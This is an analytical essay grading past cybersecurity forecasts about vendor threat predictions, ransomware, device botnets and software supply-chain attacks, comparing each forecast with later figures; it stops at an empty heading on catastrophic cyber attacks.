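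Private data helps vendors describe what is happening now. In its review of 2024, Kaspersky reported a 25% rise in detections of APT attacks from January to June and a 23% increase in the abuse of flawed drivers in the second quarter. Resilience saw fewer ransomware claims but higher losses, so someone who counted only attacks would have wrongly concluded that the damage was falling.

The evidence that such data helps predict new developments is much weaker. Kaspersky's data on 900 groups and operations did not enable it to predict when the next WannaCry would come, or whether APT groups would start tampering with AI models. Both of its strict hits for 2025 can be confirmed from public reports. The most impressive forecast in these reviews is HarfangLab's prediction that attackers would probably use AI agents in 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic described the Chinese campaign in the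 table above. HarfangLab had based its forecast on the spread of AI agents through ordinary industry, which anyone could see. This is one success, but it suggests that a good argument from public facts can work as well as a large private database.

A vendor's list of predictions is therefore more useful as a report on the current year than as a forecast of the next. When a vendor predicts that a trend will continue and gives its own figures for it, the figures are more useful than the prediction.

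### The events they missed

Kaspersky's list of predictions for 2022 did not include destructive attacks in wartime. Early that year, attackers used data-destroying malware against Ukrainian government agencies, and others hacked the KA-SAT satellite network. Both kinds of attack then appeared on the list for 2023. That list did not include attacks on file-transfer software, and in 2023 criminals stole data from many organisations through two such products, MOVEit and GoAnywhere. Kaspersky added file-transfer software to its list for 2024.

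Recorded Future's main events of 2024 include the ransomware attacks on Change Healthcare and the theft of data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake. The Snowflake attackers exploited cloud software and valid login details, a method that none of the nine headings on Kaspersky's 2024 list covers. Kaspersky rightly expected trouble in open-source software in 2025, but it did not mention the connections between commercial cloud services. In August, attackers used those connections to get from a sales tool called Drift into the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. Attacks that year also disrupted the Japanese drinks company Asahi and Jaguar Land Rover, which had to shut down manufacturing systems. Kucherin cites both to support a prediction that ransomware gangs will increasingly aim to destroy infrastructure in 2026.

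In Kaspersky's defence, its list is about advanced groups and some of these attacks were ordinary crime, but that doesn't help a reader who used the list to set priorities. To its credit, Fidelis Security named two large developments of early 2026 that its own forecast had left out: attacks on the software that connects companies to AI models, and the theft of login details from about 74,000 Fortinet firewalls.

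Claims about how security works can last longer than forecasts of next year's attacks. In June 2026 the trade publication Dark Reading marked its twentieth anniversary by asking five former columnists to choose their favourite piece and reflect on it. Schneier (2026), in *Cyber Pioneers Ponder Past as Prologue*, chose a 2010 column arguing that cryptography could not solve the main problems of network security, such as viruses, break-ins and stolen card numbers. He still thinks so, and he has had little reason since to change his mind. This is a much weaker test than grading a list of predictions, because columnists are unlikely to pick a piece that aged badly and his claim had no deadline.

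Schneier's explanation suggests why the yearly predictions are hard to get right. Adding one bit to an encryption key takes the defender almost no extra computation and doubles the attacker's work, so the defender keeps a large and predictable lead. Defenders have no such lead in the rest of computer security, where a new attack or defence can shift the advantage overnight. Schneier now considers AI superhuman at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. He expects it will probably learn to write the patches too, but doesn't predict whether attackers or defenders will win.

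## Forecasts of ransomware

Vendors' lists look one year ahead, but forecasts of ransomware can be checked over a much longer period. Two researchers described the modern attack in 1996, long before criminals made much money from it. Other forecasters have since predicted when ransomware would decline and how much it would cost the world.

### The kind of attack

In 1989 Joseph Popp sent around 20,000 infected floppy disks to AIDS researchers in 90 countries. The program on them encrypted file names and told victims to post a cheque for up to $378 to a post office box in Panama. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2025), only investigators reportedly paid. The program used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the names, and anyone who examined the code could find that key.

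Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how an attacker could keep victims from finding the key to their files by studying the virus. The attacker uses public-key cryptography, in which one key locks data and a different one unlocks it, and puts only the locking key in the virus. On each machine, the virus generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, locks that random key with the attacker's key and erases the unlocked copy. The victim sends the locked random key to the attacker with the ransom, and the attacker unlocks it and sends it back. One victim can't use another's random key, because each machine has a different one.

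They built a working version for Macintosh computers that took up less than 7 kilobytes and needed about 12 seconds to attack. They proposed defences that included frequent backups and closer control over who could use encryption tools.

Ransomware still locks files this way, so the paper predicted the mechanism correctly. Its account of the business was much less complete. The ransom note it described would have displayed the attacker's phone number, although the paper added that the two sides could exchange encrypted messages on a public bulletin board. It discussed electronic money mainly as a target, with the virus encrypting the victim's digital cash until the victim handed over half. It also described an attacker demanding a confidential file as the ransom, but it did not predict that criminals would threaten to publish stolen data or rent out ransomware as a service.

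| Year | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Crude first attempt | Popp's floppy disks |
| 1996 | Warning and demonstration | Young and Yung's paper and test virus |
| 2009 | Anonymous payment | Bitcoin appears |
| 2012 | Criminal service | The makers of Reveton sell their ransomware to other criminals |
| 2013 | First mass use | CryptoLocker collects over $27 million in two months |
| 2015 | Large targets | SamSam's operators begin attacking hospitals, governments and companies |
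| 2017 | Large-scale harm | WannaCry infects over 230,000 computers in 150 countries in a day |
| 2019 | Data theft for leverage | The Maze group publishes a victim's files after it misses a payment deadline |

Apart from the 1996 entry, these dates come from the Canadian Centre's history. Some of the "firsts" are only the first reported cases.

### The date

Seventeen years passed between the paper and CryptoLocker. In a retrospective also titled *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (2017) recall that some experts told them no victim would ever pay. Others thought an attacker would gain no more from encrypting a disk than from erasing it. A reviewer of their 2004 book found it of "little practical use" to people who studied malicious software.

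The sceptics were wrong about whether victims would pay, but they would have done well in a forecasting tournament. Someone who predicted every January from 1997 to 2012 that the attack would not take off that year would have been right all 16 times. Young and Yung's capability forecast gave no date or probability, so it was little help to anyone deciding when to spend money on defences.

The paper did give a clue to the timing, noting that the attack could translate directly into lost dollars "if electronic money is implemented". The Canadian Centre credits Bitcoin with helping to make ransomware profitable, because it gave criminals a way to collect and launder payments. A forecaster watching for anonymous digital payment would have had a useful warning in 2009, when Bitcoin launched, though ransomware's first big success came four years later.

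The advice about backups lasted longer than most security advice does. Backups alone were enough until 2019, when Maze began publishing stolen files.

### Turning points

In November 2016, the antivirus company McAfee (2016) published a prediction by its researcher Christiaan Beek under the heading "Ransomware subsides in the second half of 2017". Beek expected the No More Ransom alliance, new anti-ransomware products and continued police action to "reduce the volume and effectiveness of ransomware attacks" by the end of 2017. He thought experienced gangs would carry on, but the many small groups that had copied them would fade. McAfee put the forecast more bluntly in its one-page summary, predicting that ransomware would peak in the middle of 2017.

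This is a better forecast than most in the vendors' lists because it has a direction and a deadline, and predicts that a threat will shrink. But it doesn't specify how to measure the threat, and different measures give different results. The evidence comes from McAfee's later reports and from two other security firms, SonicWall (2018) and Recorded Future (2018).

| Measure | What happened | Supports the forecast? |
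|---|---|---|
| New ransomware samples, McAfee (2018) | Up 35% in the last quarter of 2017 | No |
| Attacks recorded by SonicWall | 638 million in 2016, 184 million in 2017 | Yes, but the totals don't separate the two halves of 2017 |
| Large campaigns, Recorded Future | Declined towards the end of 2017 | Yes |
| Variants tracked by Recorded Future | 635 in January 2017, 1,105 in February 2018 | No |
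| Number of ransom payments, McAfee | Down over the year to late 2017; no figure given | Yes |

A sample is a distinct malicious file. Criminals can produce thousands of slightly different files to get past antivirus software, so the number of samples can rise while attacks fall. The year's two most famous outbreaks, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, also fit a midyear peak. (McAfee noted that neither had a working way to release victims' files, so they may have been sabotage rather than extortion.) But NCN Online (2017) relayed McAfee's report of a new version of Locky, an established ransomware family, in the third quarter, when ransomware should have been subsiding.

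"Partly true" seems a fair grade for the forecast's wording. But the forecast was a poor guide for setting a security budget, because the decline in mass attacks did not mean that ransomware was going away.

The forecast wrongly assumed that criminals who met better defences would give up. In its predictions for 2018, McAfee reported that backups, free decryption tools and greater awareness had reduced payments, but that attackers were responding by pursuing victims who could pay more. SamSam's operators had already been doing this for a year when Beek wrote. The prediction that small groups would disappear is also doubtful. McAfee saw slightly fewer ransomware families, but Recorded Future saw smaller campaigns and 74% more variants.

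One analyst, Liska (2017), rejected McAfee's forecast in January 2017. In *7 Ransomware Trends to Watch for in 2017*, he argued that attackers would keep using ransomware as long as it was profitable. He expected it to change and become one of many tools for hackers who had already broken in. That describes the following years well, although he doubted that the number of attacks would fall, and it probably did.

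In its next forecast, McAfee took this into account and predicted that attackers would turn to richer targets. It correctly listed businesses, but it also listed executives' cars, expensive phones and the thermostats of wealthy families, none of which appears in the Canadian Centre's history of the following years.

A more recent forecast missed a turn in the opposite direction, when ransomware payments fell in 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said in August 2024 that the year was "set to be the highest-grossing year yet" for ransomware, as BleepingComputer (2024) reported. Payments so far were about 2% higher than in the same period of 2023. The median payment had risen from $200,000 in early 2023 to $1.5 million in June 2024, according to SecurityWeek (2024), and one victim had paid a record $75 million. But payments for all of 2024 totaled $892 million, about 19%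 less than the $1.1 billion paid in 2023. The forecast was wrong even though it covered less than five months and Chainalysis can watch payments arrive on a public ledger, which provides some of the best data available on crime.

The company had good figures on how much victims were paying and extrapolated from them, but a shrinking share of victims were agreeing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives that share as 72% in 2023, 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025.

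Even the direction of the latest change is uncertain. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts payments for 2025 at $820 million, 8% below the revised 2024 figure of $892 million. But Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to grow to about $900 million as it identifies more payments. The first estimates for the two years show a 1% rise in payments, while attacks claimed by the gangs rose by 50%.

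### Size

The most widely repeated forecasts of ransomware's cost come from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. Its *Global Ransomware Damage Costs To Exceed $265 Billion By 2031* (2021) lists the firm's earlier figures as $5 billion for 2017, $8 billion for 2018, $11.5 billion for 2019 and $20 billion for 2021. Its *Global Ransomware Damage Cost Predictions in USD, 2025 to 2031* (2025) gives $57 billion for 2025, $74 billion for 2026 and $276 billion for 2031.

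The figures after 2021 all start from $20 billion and grow by 30% a year. SC Media's *Global ransomware toll poised to surpass $265B in 10 years* describes the 30% as growth in the number of incidents, but the firm's own predicted attack counts grow more slowly. Morgan (2025), in *Global Ransomware Damage Costs Predicted To Exceed $275 Billion By 2031*, puts attacks at about 7,850 a day in 2021 and 43,200 a day in 2031, which is growth of only 19% a year.

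The series' starting figure, $325 million for 2015, is also questionable. McAfee's 2016 report cites the same figure, from an industry study, as an amount that a single ransomware family's revenue could exceed. This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the 15-fold rise in the series between 2015 and 2017 compares one family's revenue with the whole world's losses.

No one measures global ransomware damage, so the closest available comparison is the payments that Chainalysis traces. The 2023 and 2024 projections below apply the firm's 30% growth rate.

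| Year | Projected damage | Traced ransom payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34 billion | $1.1 billion | 31 |
| 2024 | $44 billion | $892 million | 49 |
| 2025 | $57 billion | About $900 million, after expected revisions | 63 |

The FBI's internet crime centre recorded even smaller losses from ransomware, about $12.5 million for 2024. That figure is certainly far too low, since the record payment that year was six times as large. The FBI counts only what victims report, many of those who report give no amount, and the figure excludes lost business and repair costs.

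At the other extreme, Morgan's definition at Cybersecurity Ventures includes ransoms, downtime, lost productivity, destroyed data, stolen intellectual property, fraud, investigation, restoration, legal costs and harm to reputation. Much of this is real damage that a count of payments leaves out, especially now that most victims refuse to pay and have to rebuild instead.

A rough comparison with SamSam suggests that the definition explains only part of the gap. US prosecutors said SamSam's operators collected about $6 million and caused over $30 million in losses, or about five dollars of damage for each dollar of ransom. At that ratio, $900 million in payments would mean $4.5 billion in damage in 2025. The true ratio is probably higher today because fewer victims pay, but even a ratio of 20 to 1 would give only $18 billion, about a third of the projection. The rest would have to come from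 uncounted attacks or from harms that are very hard to price, such as damage to reputation.

The definition also doesn't explain why the ratio doubled in two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports that payments were somewhat lower in 2025 than in 2020 and 2021, while the projected damage nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025. If both figures are right, costs other than payments must have grown very quickly.

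There is some evidence that they did. A Canadian government survey, which the Canadian Centre cites, found that businesses' recovery costs from cyber incidents rose from about 400 million Canadian dollars in 2019 to 1.2 billion in 2023. That is an increase of about 32% a year, close to the assumed 30%, although the survey covers only one country and includes every type of incident, not just ransomware.

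The same survey makes the firm's estimate for all cybercrime look implausible. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (2025) puts the 2025 total at $10.5 trillion. Canada has about 2% of the world's economy, so if businesses in every country had recovery costs in proportion to its economy, the world total for 2023 would have been around 60 billion Canadian dollars, or about US$44 billion. The firm's estimate is more than 200 times that, and household losses and business costs other than recovery would have to account for the difference. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI totaled $16.6 billion in 2024.

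The firm's forecasts for ransomware and for cybercrime as a whole also fit together oddly. It expects ransomware to grow by 30% a year between 2025 and 2031 and all cybercrime by about 2.5%, but it doesn't explain why the rest should nearly stop growing.

The $57 billion figure could still be right, but the firm has never named a source that would let anyone check it. The firm's chart still labels the figures for 2015 and 2021 "predictions". A company that sells ransomware recovery sponsored the 2025 report. The series can remind buyers that ransoms are a small part of the damage, but its totals are too poorly sourced to use in a budget.

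### Recent forecasts with numbers

The Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* are much easier to check. In spring 2025, a panel of forecasters estimated how many ransomware attacks organisations would report to the NCSC between September 2024 and August 2025. Its central estimate was 341, and it gave an 80% chance that the number would fall between 276 and 431.

The two previous counts were 297 and 317. Another increase of 20 would give 337, which is almost the same as the panel's central estimate. The panel added an interval, which is wider on the high side because several forecasters saw a small chance of rapid growth. When the forecasters assumed that an AI model passed a certain hacking benchmark, their estimate rose only to 353, partly because so little of the year remained.

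The estimate cannbe scored until it can be compared with an NCSC count made on the same basis. The panel will beat a forecast of "same as last year" only if that count is above 329. A count inside the panel's 80% interval would be encouraging, but one result is very little evidence of whether the panel's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time.

The panel also gave a 13% chance that, before 30 August 2025, ransomware would take down part of the UK's critical infrastructure for at least seven days. To get a base rate, its members started by listing six serious attacks since 2017, including WannaCry, which led at least 80 hospital trusts to cancel or divert services. One forecaster thought four of the six would qualify, or about one every two years, which gives roughly 17% for the four months left. Others gave lower estimates because a week is a long outage.

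The forecasters complained that they didn't know which organisations counted as critical infrastructure. That spring, a ransomware attack led Marks & Spencer to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks. Food is one of the UK's critical sectors, but most people wouldn't call a retailer's website infrastructure. The forecast's Brier score is an excellent 0.02 if neither this attack nor any other counts, but 0.76 if this one does.

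The panel's 80% interval for the average UK ransom payment ran from £649,000 to £1.6 million. It needed to be that wide because the average had fallen from £1.5 million to £870,000 in one year.

The Canadian Centre's outlook runs to 2027, so it is too early to grade fully, but most of its judgements will be hard to grade even then. The Centre expects ransomware to "remain a significant threat" and says that every organisation is almost certainly at risk "at some point". It also judges that some criminals will almost certainly adopt AI, but describes them as already using it to write malicious software and negotiate with victims.

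The outlook reports that incidents known to the Centre rose by an average of 26% a year from 2021 to 2025, though the 2025 figure is an estimate. It forecasts that the threat will keep growing but does not forecast whether that pace will continue. Its most testable judgement is that most ransomware groups will "likely" go on encrypting files, even though some have switched to only stealing data. A count of the active groups that still encrypt files at the end of 2027 would show whether this was correct.

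## Forecasts of device botnets and supply-chain attacks

Ransomware went from a research paper to mass use in 17 years. Device botnets went from a well-known warning to a famous attack in about three years, and for tampered software the same step took 33 years. The early warnings explained a weakness but gave no date. Forecasts with dates and numbers came after the first disasters, and most were either wrong about the timing or impossible to check.

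### Botnet warnings before Mirai

Schneier (2014), in *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure*, warned of "a security disaster" once hackers noticed that routers were easier to break into than computers. Chipmakers and the companies that assemble the devices both earn thin profits and move on quickly to the next product, so nobody has the job of writing security updates. One survey had found that the software in home routers was four to five years older than the routers themselves. Even when an update existed, owners usually had to find and install it themselves.

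Some of this was already happening. Criminals had hijacked 4.5 million routers in Brazil for financial fraud, and Symantec had just reported a worm that targeted routers and cameras. In 2012 an anonymous researcher had taken over about 420,000 poorly protected devices and used them to map the internet. Schneier thought the only thing missing was "some easy-to-use hacker tools" for people with little skill.

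He was right about the tools. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread through cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. Its author published the code at the end of September. Three weeks later, attackers used hijacked devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Schneier (2017) recalled that the attack took down Twitter, Reddit, Netflix and many other sites.

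The 2014 essay correctly identified the devices and the trigger, but it blamed missing updates, while Mirai mainly relied on passwords that nobody had changed. The FBI came closer in September 2015, when it listed default passwords among the main risks of connected devices in a public notice, but it expected criminals to use the devices for spam and data theft. Neither warning mentioned that flooding one supplier with traffic could take down hundreds of websites. Forrester concluded that companies need a second provider of the service Dyn offered, but only after the attack.

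### Botnet forecasts with numbers

The size of a flood is usually given in gigabits per second (Gbps) or terabits per second (Tbps), where 1 Tbps is 1,000 Gbps. According to Digitalisation World (2017), the largest attacks on record reached 300 Gbps in 2013, 400 Gbps in 2014 and 500 Gbps in 2015. For the Mirai attacks that followed, *Be Ready* (Hughes, 2017) gives 1.1 Tbps for one on the French hosting company OVH and a reported 1.2 Tbps for the one on Dyn.

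Many forecasters took this jump as the start of a steeper trend. Deloitte (2017) predicted 10 million attacks that year, with a typical attack of 1.25 to 1.5 Gbps and an average of one a month reaching a terabit per second. It gave as reasons that vulnerable devices were multiplying, connections were getting faster and unskilled attackers could now find the malware online. *Terabit Scale Multi Vector DDoS Attacks to Become the New Normal*, from Corero, which sells protection against such attacks, made a similar prediction. Forrester expected an attack from connected devices to "dwarf anything we've seen to date".

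*The DDoS threat landscape in 2017* (APNIC, 2018) lists the largest attack in the yearly survey by Arbor, a network security company, as 600 Gbps in 2017, down from 800 Gbps in 2016. Arbor's 2016 figure is lower than those for the attacks on OVH and Dyn, so the starting point was also in dispute. In 2020, Google disclosed that it had absorbed a 2.5 Tbps attack in September 2017. This raised the number of known terabit attacks in 2017 from none to one, but the attack came from badly configured servers, not a device botnet.

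In 2020, Cisco made a longer-range forecast that DDoS attacks would grow from 9 million in 2018 to 15.4 million in 2023. NETSCOUT's *Top 6 DDoS Lessons from 1H 2023* counts nearly 7.9 million in the first half of 2023. *Security Threat Report on rise of DDoS attacks* cites NETSCOUT's count of 7 million for the second half, for a total of about 14.9 million.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
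| Deloitte: a terabit attack each month of 2017 | One known, disclosed in 2020 | False |
| Deloitte: over 10 million attacks in 2017 | 9 million in 2018, by Cisco's figures | Probably false |
| Deloitte: average size of at least 1.25 Gbps | About 1 Gbps in Cisco's later report | Probably false |
| Corero: terabit attacks the norm in 2017 | One known | False |
| Forrester: a device-based attack far larger than any before | No such attack reported in 2017 | False |
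| Cisco: 15.4 million attacks in 2023 | 14.9 million, by NETSCOUT's count | Close |

Extending the trend from before Mirai in a straight line would have worked better for 2017. The record had been growing by 100 Gbps a year, which gives 700 Gbps for 2017, close to Arbor's figure of 600 Gbps. But the same trend gives only 1.5 Tbps for 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a device botnet called Aisuru/Kimwolf launched a 35-second attack in November 2025 that peaked at 31.4 Tbps.

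Between Dyn and that attack, the record attack size doubled about every two years on average, though it rose in jumps. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* lists a record of 7.3 Tbps in May 2025. At the average pace, the record would have reached about 9 Tbps by November, less than a third of the actual figure. Terabit attacks are now common. Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web, blocked 251 of them between July and September 2026, according to its report for that quarter. Deloitte predicted the trend correctly, but a company that bought protection based on its forecast would have bought it several years too early.

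Cisco's forecast did well partly because it was for a total of millions of small events, which one clever attacker can't change much. But how accurate it looks also depends on who counts the attacks and which kinds they include. ITdaily's *Cloudflare records 31.4 Tbps attack record in quarterly report* puts Cloudflare's total at 47.1 million attacks in 2025, up 236% in two years. That implies about 14 million in 2023, which also supports Cisco's forecast. However, Cloudflare classed 5.2 million of its 2023 attacks as floods of web requests. Without those, the total is about 9 million and Cisco's forecast is 75% too high.

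The counts have since moved further apart. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) puts NetScout's count for the first half of 2026 at 9.1 million, only 15% more than three years earlier. Cloudflare (2026) counted 23.2 million over the same months, even without including web-request floods. About 97% of the attacks Cloudflare counted stayed under 500 megabits per second, and 91% ended within ten minutes. Such attacks can still knock an unprotected website offline, but the total is a poor measure of the damage.

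Police action makes the next forecast harder. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which had together hijacked more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). Cloudflare suggests that this may explain why terabit attacks fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because terabit attacks rose from 130 to 805 in the second quarter, after the takedown. Another possible cause is that attacks bounced off exposed Windows directory servers surged in the second quarter and almost vanished in the third. Mirai's descendants are still active. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classes as Mirai, a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

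### From Thompson's compiler to the XZ backdoor

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a stealthy supply-chain attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into software a computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in.

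Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the trick, so Thompson added a second one. The altered compiler detected when it was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both tricks into the copy. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later compiler would still contain the backdoor, although no one could find it by reading the code. He concluded that you can't fully trust software you did not write yourself. He credited the idea to an earlier Air Force security review.

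In 2015 attackers circulated XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's tool for writing apps, which inserted malicious code into developers' products without their knowledge. The first enormously expensive case was NotPetya in June 2017, which the White House later estimated had caused about $10 billion in damage. The attackers hijacked the updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and the malware spread from there through the networks of multinational companies. That September, researchers found that attackers had tampered with CCleaner, a PC cleanup tool. More than two million people had installed the bad version, but the attackers sent second-stage malware to only about 40 machines, at technology and telecom companies.

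Kaspersky put more supply-chain attacks at the top of its predictions for 2018. In July 2018, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center called 2017 a watershed, citing seven significant software supply-chain attacks reported publicly that year, compared with four in the previous three years. Both were right to expect more, but the forecast was obvious after a year like 2017, and a company couldn't use it to work out which of its hundreds of suppliers to worry about.

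In December 2020, investigators discovered that one of those suppliers was SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages company networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had put malware on the machine that compiled Orion. The malware replaced a source file with an altered version during compilation and then restored the original, so the developers saw only clean code. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised software, and the hackers carried out further intrusions at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The method resembled the one Thompson had described, though he had not mentioned network-management software or spies.

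The XZ backdoor of 2024 is harder to grade. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and then hid a backdoor in it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins on his test machine took half a second too long. Most Linux systems had not yet received the bad version. A forecast that attackers would try this was correct, but Freund's investigation was the only reason a forecast of great damage was wrong.

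### The worm that npm knew about

Programmers also depend on thousands of small packages of free code, which they download from public registries. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm. In January 2016 Sam Saccone, a software engineer, reported in *npm hydra worm disclosure* that a single malicious package could spread across most of npm "very quickly" and deliver a targeted attack to companies.

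An npm package can run a script on a developer's computer as soon as the developer installs it. A malicious script could use the developer's saved login to add itself to every package the developer publishes, and then infect anyone who installs those. CERT Coordination Center's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) adds that projects often accept new versions of a package automatically, which would help such a worm spread. InfoQ's *NPM Worm Vulnerability Disclosed* (2016) notes that the weakness was as old as npm and that people had known about it for years.

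npm decided to keep the scripts. Its reply, in CERT Coordination Center's *npm Affected* (2016), was that many package managers relied on them, and that trying to spot the bad ones would turn into a game of cat and mouse. If a worm appeared, npm would block all publishing and remove the infected packages. npm told worried users how to turn off install scripts themselves. Bruant (2016), in *Defeating the npm worm*, objected that a protection people have to switch on leaves everybody else exposed.

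npm's decision looked reasonable for nine years. The closest call came in 2018, when attackers put a malicious script in eslint-scope, a package with 59 million downloads. jamie.build's *How to build an npm worm* describes the attack as an attempted worm that failed only because of a bug.

A working worm called Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) relays an account from Sygnia, which helps victims recover. The attackers typically take over the account of a popular package's maintainer, and the worm then spreads through install scripts, much as Saccone described. It also searches each machine for passwords and keys to cloud services. Some victims used their own infected packages internally, so they risked reinfection while cleaning up.

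More worms followed in 2026. Two articles about the ChainDrop worm, published on the same day in August, gave package counts that differ by a factor of three (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*; TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). The two billion figure is the number of times developers and their machines normally install those packages in a month, not the number of victims. In September an older Shai-Hulud payload reappeared after 111 days, in four package releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, writes that such a worm can poison hundreds of packages within hours, which leaves npm little time to use its emergency stop.

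### Gartner's 45%

The most quoted number about supply-chain attacks comes from Gartner. In *How Software Engineering Leaders Can Mitigate Software Supply Chain Security Risks*, Bhat, Gardner and Horvath (2021) predicted that "by 2025" 45% of organisations worldwide would have experienced an attack on their software supply chains. This was three times as many as in 2021, which implies a 2021 figure of 15%.

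The forecast has a number and a date, but no specified survey that would settle it. "By 2025" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "Will have experienced" seems to mean ever, in which case the total can't fall as long as the same organisations are counted. The definition of an attack is also very broad, covering any compromise of software, or of anything it depends on, at any stage of its "development, delivery and usage". The report's examples of supply-chain risk include the Equifax breach, although nobody had tampered with the software and the hackers exploited a known flaw that Equifax had failed to fix.

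If exploiting a known flaw counts, the forecast nearly came true within five months. In December 2021 attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free component found in a huge number of programs. Within days the security company Check Point reported attempts on over 40% of corporate networks. Other measures give other answers:

| What counts as experiencing an attack | Evidence | Was 45% right? |
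|---|---|---|
| Someone tried to exploit a flaw in a shared component | Check Point, 2021: over 40% of corporate networks | Almost, four years early |
| The organisation heard of an attack or flaw in its software supply chain | BlackBerry survey, 2022: 80% in a year | Yes |
| A supply-chain threat directly affected the business | Capterra survey, 2023: 61% of US businesses in a year | Yes |
| Gartner's own estimate for 2024, on one reading | 54% | Yes |
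| Gartner's own estimate for 2024, on another reading | 32% | Probably not |
| The organisation noticed an attack that came through a supplier | UK government survey, 2025: 43% of businesses noticed an attack of any kind in a year | Probably not |

Both Gartner rows come from one sentence in *The Software Supply Chain Security Playbook* (Lord, Bhat and Horvath, 2025), which forecast that 80% of organisations would have experienced software supply-chain attacks by 2028, "a 48% increase from 2024". The 2024 figure was 54% if the increase is relative, or 32% if it is 48 percentage points. The relative reading is more natural and would mean that the 2021 forecast came true early, but the only confirmation would then come from Gartner, which made the forecast.

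The British survey is the best evidence against the 45% forecast. Of the 43% of businesses that noticed an attack, most had noticed phishing, so the share attacked through a supplier in one year must be far lower. Several years of attacks could add up to 45%, but only if they hit mostly different businesses each year. But many victims of a tampered update never find out. BlackBerry and Capterra found higher numbers partly because they asked about flaws and threats as well as attacks. BlackBerry also sells security software.

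The fairest grade for the forecast is "unresolved". Its number has still been useful to companies that hand out copies of Gartner's reports, such as Sonatype, which sells tools for checking open-source packages.

### What the warnings left out

The lag between each warning and the first large attack depends on which attacks count as large. Counting the hijacking of routers in Brazil would put the first large attack before Schneier's warning, and counting XcodeGhost would shorten the lag after Thompson's warning to 31 years.

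| Threat | Early clear warning | First demonstration | First large event | Years from warning to event | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device botnets | Schneier, 2014 | 420,000 devices map the internet, 2012 | Attack on Dyn, 2016 | 3 | Four botnets with over 3 million devices, 2026 |
| Tampered software from a supplier | Thompson, 1984 | Thompson's compiler, 1984 | NotPetya, 2017 | 33 | No agreed count |
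| Worms in package registries | Saccone, 2016 | Saccone's method, 2016 | Shai-Hulud, 2025 | 9 | 400 to 1,300 packages in one outbreak, 2026 |

None of these forecasts combined a mechanism, a type of victim and a date. Thompson and Saccone explained exactly how their attacks would work, and Saccone also named a type of victim, though only the broad category of companies. Schneier named the devices and the trigger but only part of the method. None of the three gave a date. Deloitte, Cisco and Gartner gave dates and numbers but said little about who would be harmed or how.

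A warning without a date can still be worth acting on if the fix takes little money or effort. A developer who followed npm's advice in 2016 and turned off install scripts would have accepted some inconvenience for nine years and then been protected against worms that rely on those scripts. Replacing every router and camera in a company because of Schneier's essay would have been a much harder decision.

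### Why a weakness can wait for years

Thompson's trick takes great skill and access to somebody's compiler, and for decades it was far easier to guess a password or email someone a virus. A supply-chain attack becomes attractive when targets are well defended against ordinary attacks, or when compromising one supplier gives access to thousands of targets. Both were true of SolarWinds, whose customers included government agencies.

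The reward for attackers also has to grow. A worm in npm's early days would have had far fewer packages to infect. By the time Shai-Hulud spread, developers' machines held many keys to cloud services, and one stolen key could give an attacker access to a company's code, servers and customer data. Mirai likewise needed millions of cheap cameras with permanent internet connections, and a market for attacks that knock websites offline.

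The people who could fix the weakness often have little reason to. A router's maker doesn't pay for the damage when attackers use the router to flood someone else's website with traffic. Turning off install scripts would have immediately broken many legitimate packages, while a worm was only a possibility, and each year without one made npm's choice to leave the scripts on look better.

Chance matters too, since a bug stopped the eslint-scope attack and a half-second delay exposed the XZ backdoor. Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster gave a 50% chance that the npm worm was a real danger, with a 10% chance of a major outbreak each year, and a 50% chance that it would never happen. If the danger was real, the chance of nine years without a major outbreak was 0.9⁹, or 39%. After those nine years, the forecaster should still give the danger a probability of 0.39 / (0.39 + 1), or 28%, and a major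 outbreak in the tenth year a probability of about 3%.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the most important evidence, the 2018 eslint-scope attack, which showed that somebody was willing to try. A forecaster who noticed it should have nearly ruled out the possibility that the worm would never come, and returned to an estimate of about 10% a year. The outbreak came seven years later, an ordinary wait for an event with a 10% chance each year.

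## Forecasts of catastrophic cyber attacks

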